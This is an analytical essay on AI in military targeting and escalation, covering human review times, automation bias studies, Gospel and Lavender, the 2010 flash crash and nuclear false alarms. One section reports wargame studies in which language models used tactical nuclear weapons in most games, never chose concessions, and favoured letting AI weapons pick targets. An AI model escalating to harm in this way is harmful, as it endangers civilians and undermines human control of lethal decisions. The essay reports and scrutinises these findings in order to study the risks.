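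The video did contain evidence against the strike. Said found that a child was visible two minutes before the launch, but the strike team did not see the child in time. "I had the luxury of time to review that data over weeks," he said in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, adding that the team had the same data but had to decide within hours. Said also had an advantage he didn't mention there, because he already knew that children had died and so knew what to look for.

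### How Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument has held up

Minab supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument about data. Software had made it very easy to turn records into a list of targets, so the quality of the records mattered more. Kabul fits their argument less well. The data were good enough for Said to find the child, but the people failed at interpretation, the step that they call prediction and that machines now do with less effort. They may be right that the human part of war is becoming more important, but that doesn't mean people are good at it.

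The forecast of more complex organisations has had mixed results. If Scarlet Dragon's figures are right, a targeting cell can shrink from 2,000 people to 20, but that comparison leaves out the staff who maintain the databases, update the no-strike list and check for civilians. Minab suggests that the Pentagon had too few of these staff. The prediction that opponents would attack data has already come true in a crude form, since decoys that draw missiles do so by giving the attacker false information about a target.

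Goldfarb and Lindsay also expected friction and controversy instead of rapid robotic wars. The war in Iran brought the controversy, but also very rapid strikes. Steven Feldstein complained to O'Connor that leaders had confused fast strikes with victory. His complaint is about judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, which easier prediction has not provided.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian deaths, the minimum benefit that defenders of targeting software claim for better prediction. Civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced. The rise doesn't show that Maven was responsible, because the Trump administration loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and attacks became more frequent. But an increase in strikes can outweigh a lower error rate. For example, software that halves the error rate while tripling the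 number of strikes produces 50% more mistakes.

Newer AI weakens the 2022 paper's assumption that good data will be scarce whatever the software can do. At Minab, the missing fact was on a public website. A language model can search for a site by name, read pages in Persian and compare them with a target record, which no one would have had time to do for thousands of sites. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic check against services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine. This would supply context as well as prediction, at least for places that appear online. People would still have to decide how much certainty a strike requires and how many staff to employ on checking. The Pentagon had made its staffing decision before the war began.

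### What more time or more speed would have changed

The school building at Minab was not going to move, so commanders would have lost little by leaving it off the first day's list until someone had checked it. But time alone would not have been enough, because the database entry had been wrong for at least seven years and several reviews had left it unchanged. The entry needed to be checked against a recent image or a simple internet search, and machines could have done both quickly. At ten seconds per site, software could check 1,000 sites in under three hours. Even if it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them, people would have about 50 extra sites to look at, which would take 12 and a half hours at 15 minutes each.

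An hour's delay would also have saved lives, even if planners had still not known about the school, because parents were already on their way and most of the children would probably have left by then. Planners who knew about the school could have spared the building and attacked the base at night, when the classrooms were empty.

Waiting seemed much riskier in Kabul, because a real bomber might have reached the airport. Yet if the same team had watched for another eight hours, it would probably have seen more ambiguous stops and grown more confident. It might have been more useful to give a second team, which had not spent the day following the car, ten minutes to argue that the driver was innocent. Software that searched the video for children might also have been more useful, if it could recognise a child in that footage. It would have had two minutes to raise an alert, which would still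 have had to reach the people controlling the missile through the communications that Said found had broken down.

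## Human review at machine pace

The usual safeguard against mistakes like the one at Minab is to have a person approve each strike. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper of CENTCOM as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In September, however, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A reviewer can prevent a mistake only if they have enough time to check the target, access to information the software missed, and the willingness to disagree with it. In one experiment, army cadets resisted a machine's wrong advice better than civilians did, but the test took 12 minutes and nobody was in danger.

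### What fits into 72 seconds

At the Army's hoped-for 1,000 decisions an hour, each person in a cell of 20 has 72 seconds per decision. More generally, with *n* reviewers, *r* targets an hour and *k* people checking each target, each check can take

3,600*n* / (*kr*) seconds.

If one person checks each target, that person has 72 seconds. If two people must check it, each has 36 seconds. Giving everyone ten minutes' rest an hour reduces these times to 60 and 30 seconds.

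If the picture is clear, a reviewer can see within a minute that a box on the screen surrounds a lorry and not a missile launcher, but deciding whether to attack takes longer. The times below are rough guesses for reviewing a building that software has recommended as a target.

| Check | Time |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the image matches the label | 90 seconds |
| Look for a second, independent source | 2 minutes |
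| Compare the target's record with a recent image | 15 minutes |
| Look for civilians and estimate the harm to them | 5 minutes |
| Check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement | 90 seconds |
| Total | 25 minutes |

At this rate, 20 people can check 48 targets an hour, and checking 1,000 would take more than 400 people.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Army, because a decision can also mean dismissing a target. If reviewers dismiss 900 of the 1,000 after ten seconds each, they use two and a half of the cell's 20 hours of labour and have ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100. That is still less than half the time the full check takes, and reviewers who look for only ten seconds will sometimes dismiss a real launcher.

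Software can also do part of the checking. If it compared each record with a recent image and people did the rest, a check would take ten minutes and the cell could handle 120 targets an hour. The reviewers would then depend on software for the check as well as for the recommendation, which is a problem if both use the same faulty data.

People can spend longer than 72 seconds on much less serious decisions. In a hiring experiment, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (*Check the box!*, 2023) recorded how long participants looked at the data behind an AI system's assessments of job candidates. The groups averaged between two and four minutes on one level of that data alone.

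### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026) argue in *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments* that when software proposes the options, a person's work shifts from deliberating to validating. Validation can fail in two opposite ways.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The paper's example is the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. An analyst who looks only at the parts of an image that software has marked can miss a launcher in the same way. In an error of commission, a person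 follows the machine's wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when they fired on a British Tornado in 2003.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even when that output is more reliable than the alternative. An analyst who has seen the software mistake a barn for a tank may start to dismiss its correct labels too.

The share of recommendations a reviewer accepts is not enough to detect either problem. Accepting 99 per cent is reasonable if the software is right 99 per cent of the time and the reviewer rejects the 1 per cent that are wrong.

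Advice from software can also prevent many errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns about dangerous prescriptions. Participants made far fewer errors when the alerts were correct, but they missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were wrong. Interruptions and more complex tasks did not change the number of these two kinds of error, which surprised the researchers.

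### Why a more accurate machine may get less scrutiny

People have less reason to check a more accurate machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review which found that people made significantly more bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. That review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), linked the errors to mental load and to tasks in which advice is hard to verify. It also warned that few of the studies had compared users' errors with those of a control group working without the software.

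Not every experiment finds the effect. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants with a more reliable aid accepted more of its correct advice and decided faster, but were no worse at rejecting its wrong advice. Even if the effect is real, a more accurate machine may be safer overall, as a hypothetical comparison shows.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Software right 90% of the time | Software right 99% of the time |
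|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 10 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 50 | 1 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 50 | 9 |

With the better software, nine mistakes get through instead of 50, even though the reviewers are much less alert. But their review is nearly useless. At 1,000 decisions an hour, 20 people would work for an hour to prevent one mistake. Each of them would see a wrong recommendation about once every two hours, and Mackworth's volunteers did badly on this kind of watch.

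Targeting cells also work in conditions that make errors harder to catch. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that users are least likely to notice a mistake when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and they are near the end of a shift. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, automation bias is especially strong in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and where the screen makes acceptance the easy default. The same article describes a study in which clinicians working through difficult eye cases felt more confident with conversational AI than without it, even in cases where they changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

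One possible remedy is to make the software's advice more transparent to reviewers. This helped in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles, but showing participants how confident the software was did not. The participants had only one task, and the researchers think confidence figures might be more useful to busier people.

### Cadets and civilians

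Two experiments have tested how people use advice in a simple military task. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds in which some features were obscured and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture.

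After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether they described that source as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm. The chance was 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI too much, and that more knowledge corrects this.

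The data support that conclusion only weakly. Changing an answer is not a mistake if the advice is right, so these percentages measure reliance rather than bias. The 16 per cent figure is less certain than the others because few people scored near the top of the index, which reached almost 0.9. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so they may have had good reason to take advice.

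Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
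| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion, share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The estimate for cadets is based on only 20 such errors, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the adjusted estimates (4 to 12 per cent and 15 to 21 per cent) do not overlap.

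The real gap between cadets and the public may be wider, because wrong advice could not mislead participants who had already given the wrong answer, and the public gave more wrong answers. If people did as well in these rounds as in practice, then among those who started with the right answer, wrong advice changed the minds of about one in nine cadets and about one in three members of the public.

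The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues counted it whenever the AI gave correct advice and the participant didn't switch. But the advice was correct in roughly half the rounds, so a rate of 44 or 45 per cent would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. Most had probably already given the right answer. The researchers concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. It therefore gives little support to their conclusion that aversion was more common than bias.

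It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. Neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets, who had volunteered in return for a little course credit, may simply have tried harder than the public, whose practice scores were close to chance.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, although in the experiment the tested sources were no more likely to be right than the untested ones. Kahn and colleagues take this habit as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is a sensible one. But cadets who trust a test record will also trust a detector that did well in tests over desert and is now being used over jungle.

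Some features of the experiment probably made bias less likely than it would be in a targeting cell. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so nobody had time to grow bored or tired, and participants weren't under combat stress. They also had to commit to their own answer before they saw the machine's. An analyst using Maven sees the software's box and label first, and may find it harder to form an independent view. A force could copy the experiment by hiding the label until the analyst has recorded a judgment, but this would use up some of the time that the software saves. The survey didn't test errors of omission.

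### What the crew of the Vincennes ignored

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Writers on automation often treat this as the opposite of the Patriot accidents, a case in which the machine was right and people overruled it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the ship's Aegis system identified a civilian aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeat the claim and add that the crew rejected this output.

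The official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), does not support that version. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Soon after the airliner took off, a crew member labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Another announced that it was an F-14 fighter, because he had seen a military transponder code that Iranian F-14s used. The code may have come from another aircraft, still on the ground, because the operator's equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away from Bandar Abbas. Aegis itself recorded a different kind of code, which military aircraft can also transmit.

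Aegis tracked the aircraft's movements correctly. Its tapes show the airliner climbing past 12,000 feet at about 380 knots. Several crew members reported that it was descending, and some later remembered it at 7,800 feet. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, which appeared only as figures on the operators' displays. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had one of these displays but did not check it, and said he "had no reason to doubt" the sailors who reported the descent.

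The crew trusted one another's reports and did not check them against the accurate figures on their screens. This was not a clear case of algorithm aversion, because Aegis had produced no assessment for them to reject. A Navy medical team suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led one key operator to misperceive data that did not fit that expectation. This resembles the confirmation bias behind the Kabul strike.

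Captain Will Rogers first learned of a possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. Once the aircraft was within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide. One officer had jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

The investigators disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired had he relied only on the system's data. Crowe doubted that the altitude alone would have been decisive. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft harmless, partly because its course would not bring it close enough to threaten his ship. The inquiry found no negligence, but that finding deserves some caution because the armed forces were investigating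 themselves. The recorded altitude, which counts against the crew, is harder to dispute.

Iranian troops made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. An air-defence crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian general said that the operator took the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his commanders and had ten seconds to decide. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had moved their radar without realigning it, so the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction. Canada and Ukraine considered Iran's explanation incomplete. If it is broadly right, a few more minutes might have let the operator reach his commanders but would not have corrected the radar.

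Both crews believed that waiting might get them killed. Staff who review a list of buildings rarely have that reason to hurry, so when they get only seconds for each target, it is usually because their commanders have set the pace.

### The dispute over Gospel and Lavender

The best-known claims that human reviews last only seconds come from Israel's use of AI in Gaza. The Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and the Lavender system helps identify suspected members of armed groups. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a targeting system had produced 100 targets per day in the 2021 Gaza war, compared with about 50 per year previously.

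In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It said that the Lavender system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. It also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male, and knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

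At 20 seconds a name, 20 people could review all 37,000 in a little over ten hours. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Confirming that a target was male would have removed any women among them, but none of the men.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. In a statement quoted by Chatham House, it said that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

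In a footnote citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement.

The footnote gives no review times, so it is weak evidence against the officers' firsthand accounts. But those officers were anonymous, and their accounts may not reflect practice in every unit or throughout the war. The 20-second figure is best treated as a serious allegation about some reviews, not an established average.

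The two accounts also have more in common than the dispute suggests. At Kochavi's rate of 100 targets a day, 20 people working eight hours could spend 96 minutes on each target, so Gospel's speed would not by itself force anyone to decide in seconds. If reviews were that short, it was because commanders had decided how many people would check the targets and how much checking was enough, as the footnote also implies.

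Israel could settle much of the argument by publishing how long reviewers spent on each name and how many they rejected. If Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time and reviewers rejected only 1 per cent of its names, they approved at least nine in ten of its mistakes, however long they took. The same test would work for Maven if the Pentagon published how often its staff reject a recommended target.

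## Escalation when both sides act at machine speed

Commanders can slow down to give their reviewers more time, unless the enemy is also attacking at speed. If both sides respond automatically, each response can set off the next, and the fighting may spread before any leader understands how it began. There is no well-documented case of this between two automated forces, so the evidence comes from a stock market crash, wargames, simulations with language models and three nuclear false alarms. It suggests that automatic retaliation could make a crisis harder to stop, and that faster warning could give leaders more time to think.

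### How one response sets off the next

Suppose two navies face each other in a disputed strait, each with drones and automatic defences. A mechanical fault sends one navy's drone diving towards the other's destroyer, whose software classifies it as a missile and shoots it down. The drone's navy has set its software to attack any radar that guides a missile at its aircraft, so it fires at the destroyer. The destroyer's software fires back at the launcher on the mainland. In three steps the fault has led to an attack on a country's territory, although every rule was defensive and every program worked as intended.

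James Johnson warns in an article for CSIS that false positives could start escalation spirals, and that tactical decisions always have strategic effects. A software engineer who writes a rule for protecting drones may not know that it could lead to a strike on the mainland, because that also depends on rules the other side has kept secret.

If one side answers each attack with *a* times the force it received and the other with *b* times, each pair of responses multiplies the force by *ab*, so the exchange grows if *ab* is more than 1 and dies away if it is less. If both sides reply with 20 per cent more force than they received, the sixteenth response is about 18 times as large as the first attack. Sixteen responses take four days if staff spend six hours on each, which gives leaders time to telephone each other many times. At ten seconds each, they take less than three minutes.

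The time weapons take to arrive slows escalation. A missile flying at 300 metres per second needs five and a half minutes to cover 100 km, so sixteen responses at that distance would take an hour and a half. Forces also run out of ammunition. The fastest exchanges would be between forces very close together, or would use jamming and cyberattacks, whose effects can arrive almost at once.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

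Programs with different owners have already reacted to one another in this way in financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At 2.32 p.m. a fund manager had begun selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The manager left the selling to an algorithm that placed orders at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

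High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon tried to sell them. There were few other buyers, so they traded the contracts back and forth among themselves. The regulators found that in one 14-second period these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading counted as volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the algorithm would raise its sales from 900 a minute to 3,600, even if nobody new wanted to buy.

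At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed this pause for cascades of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. One sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders can submit new orders, and the exchange matches them with the waiting stop-loss orders, according to FIA, a futures industry association. This time buyers came back, and prices steadied and then rose.

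The pause did not change the algorithm that had driven the selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45 and that its algorithm kept selling until 2.51. It therefore sold the remaining 40,000 more than twice as fast, while prices were rising. The five-second pause interrupted a chain of automatic orders, though it was too short for a person to work out what had gone wrong in the market.

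Far fewer orders were waiting in the market after the five-second pause than before, and a second wave of selling hit individual shares, some of which traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might not be enough after a big news event (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

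The regulators' account also left out Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom American authorities charged in 2015 with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to this kind of deception. Someone who knows how other people's programs react can trigger those reactions on purpose, and an enemy would have good reason to try.

### Nobody can pause a war

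The exchange could stop everyone at once because every E-Mini order went through its computers and all the traders had accepted its rules. It also had no stake in whether prices rose or fell. States have no comparable authority above them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz called this anarchy and argued that it forces states to rely on themselves. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but agreeing on one takes hours or days, and any permanent member can veto it. Nobody can undo a missile strike the way the exchanges cancelled bad trades.

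A state that paused alone would risk being hit while it waited, and a state that was winning would have little reason to agree to a pause. Neither side could easily check that the other's software had stopped.

There are weaker substitutes. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for avoiding dangerous encounters at sea. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) proposes a similar agreement under which states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. Experts who played a wargame about uncrewed fleets in the Pacific wanted the United States to take the lead on rules for preventing collisions, and saw a case for such rules even if China did not agree (Breaking Defense, 2024).

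Restraint by one side can help to end an exchange. If one side replies with 20 per cent more force than it received and the other with 30 per cent less, each pair of responses is 16 per cent smaller than the last, and the exchange fades. A state can write a limit on its responses into its own software without anyone else's consent. But it has to accept some losses, and the limit would be a serious mistake against an enemy that had started the war deliberately and meant to continue it.

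### Why a fast war can tempt states to strike first

Michael Horowitz argues in *When Speed Kills*, a 2019 journal article, that fear of a fast war can also change what states do before anyone has fired. In NTI's *Risky Business*, he says that fighting at machine speed may let a country win sooner but can also make it lose sooner. Leaders who expect to lose within hours may worry that they will have no time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, or that an attack will kill them before they can make one.

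States can prepare for attacks that leave little time to decide by choosing their response in advance. Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before the enemy's missiles land. Under pre-delegation, leaders give local commanders authority to launch in certain circumstances. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that combined automation with pre-delegation. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree about exactly how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

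A simple calculation shows how the pressure to strike first arises. Suppose a state would suffer a loss of *W* if it waited and the enemy struck first, and a smaller loss of *S* from retaliation if it struck first itself. If *q* is the chance that the enemy is about to strike, waiting costs *qW* on average, and attacking costs *S*. Striking first looks better when

*q* > *S* / *W*.

If the enemy could retaliate with almost everything it has, *S* might be 90 per cent of *W*, and a state would have to be 90 per cent sure of an attack to gain by striking first. If fast automated weapons could destroy most of the enemy's forces in the opening minutes, *S* might fall to 30 per cent of *W*, and the state would need to be only 30 per cent sure. Because the enemy can make the same calculation, each side then has more reason to expect an attack, which also raises *q*.

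Horowitz thinks the safety of a state's second-strike forces, those that could survive an attack and retaliate, matters more than the technology, because the more confident a state is in them, the less reason it has to hand dangerous decisions to machines. On this view, the most worrying case is a state with a small or vulnerable nuclear force in a fast-moving conventional war.

Horowitz also gives the case against his own argument. Nuclear states already plan for losing a conventional war, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily surprise them into using nuclear weapons. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options. He concedes that there is too little evidence to settle the matter, because states have only begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear systems. Other incentives may outweigh the one he describes.

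Boyd wanted a fast force to confuse its opponent and make it over-react. That makes sense in a dogfight but is much less desirable against an opponent with nuclear weapons.

### People playing with machines

In 2020 RAND, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, based partly on a wargame between human players. The game was set in a future in which China was the strongest power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and every side had autonomous weapons. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. Some increased it to signal resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel.

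The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Yuna Wong, the lead author, had thought that machines might destroy one another without anyone caring much. But the fighting went on until it killed people, and "it was a different game after that", she said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The players' experience also suggested that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones. Presumably an enemy takes a ship with 300 sailors more seriously than an empty one, since killing the sailors would make a wider war much more likely.

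The researchers ran only one game and called their work exploratory. Without a matching game between slower forces, nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from speed and how much from the players or the scenario. The game is good evidence that experienced people can lose control of a situation in this way, but it doesn't show how often they would.

### Language models in simulated crises

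Researchers have since replaced the players with language models. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models as leaders of invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human players, which most such studies don't do. The study gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models, each simulating a whole team. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats surrounded an American carrier group near Taiwan, and in the second half an American AI weapon misfired and killed some of the boats' crew members. Players chose from 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts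 did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

The models were sometimes more cautious than people. They were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, but the two newer ones were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. They were poor at imitating disagreement. Their simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and whether the players were supposed to be pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. In another simulated Taiwan crisis, described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the AI's advice was more defensive than the decisions of the human team, which threatened force and used cyberattacks.

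*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a much more alarming result from newer models. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both players announced their intentions and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

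| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's move with a more violent one. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had ordered nuclear strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. The opponent saw only what happened and could not tell that it was an accident.

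No model chose any of the eight options for conceding something, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

The rules explain part of this. The player who chose the more violent option gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. A player who made a concession would usually lose territory. The scoring counted territory and surviving forces, but not civilian deaths. But the rules did not force anyone to use nuclear weapons. In the one game where neither side used them, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

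GPT-5.2 escalated far more in games with deadlines. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and never won. When it knew which turn the game would end on, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Still, a developer who tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

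A later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying details such as the country the model was advising, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, although the models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

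The two results are closer than they look. Payne's games contained about 31 choices each. If the choices were independent, a model that used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of them would use them at least once in 47 per cent of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules and from having an opponent who retaliates. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) also found that behaviour changed as a crisis went on. Across 90 simulations with three older models, an index of the civilian harm they were willing to cause rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, a change that a single-question test cannot detect.

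Models also gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, some of a model's answers were nuclear options and others were not. A commander who asked only once would not see that the answer could vary this much.

None of these simulations tested machine speed. The models took turns and had as long as they needed, and Payne's deadlines were counted in turns, not seconds. The models also weren't connected to weapons. Systems that can already fire automatically, such as Aegis and Patriot, follow written rules rather than a language model's decisions. The simulations are most relevant to software that advises commanders, like the AI planners the Air Force has tried. If a model behaves badly under some simulated conditions, that is a good reason to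 test it further before anyone relies on it. But we can't use the simulations to estimate the probability that a fielded system would start a war, because that depends on its instructions, its permitted actions and the people around it.

An armed force could learn more by running its actual engagement rules against each other millions of times at full speed. It would still have to guess the enemy's rules. The stock market flash crash of 2010 came from trading programs whose owners knew much less about one another than they thought.

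### Three false alarms

Nuclear warning systems have produced errors that people had only minutes to resolve. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that they had detected nothing, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

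On 3 June 1980, American displays showed two incoming missiles, then hundreds. The numbers kept changing and differed between headquarters. Bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip that put 2s in place of zeros in messages reporting how many missiles the sensors had detected.

The best-known false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, three weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. The Oko warning satellites reported one American missile and then four more. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the system was new and he didn't trust it, and that ground radars had detected no missiles. Investigators concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high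 clouds.

Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate his role, since his superiors would also have had to believe the warning and Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch. But he gave them a correct judgement when they had very little time to reach one themselves.

In all three cases people compared the alarm with independent data, with their idea of what a real attack would look like, or with both. How much they should doubt an alarm also depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a system never misses an attack and raises one false alarm a year. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm that day has about a one in 2,700 chance of being real. If the chance rises to one in a hundred during a crisis, the same alarm is nearly 80 per cent likely to be real. It is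 therefore reasonable to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but doing so makes a false alarm more dangerous.

The American false alarms show how each side's warning system could set off the other's. Fighters taking off and bombers starting their engines look like signs of an attack to the other side. If Soviet forces had automatically raised their own readiness in response, American sensors might have detected the change, which would have seemed to confirm the original mistake.

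All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Britain, France and the United States made the commitment together in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in November 2024. The 2022 American policy is unusually broad because it requires a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as for carrying it out.

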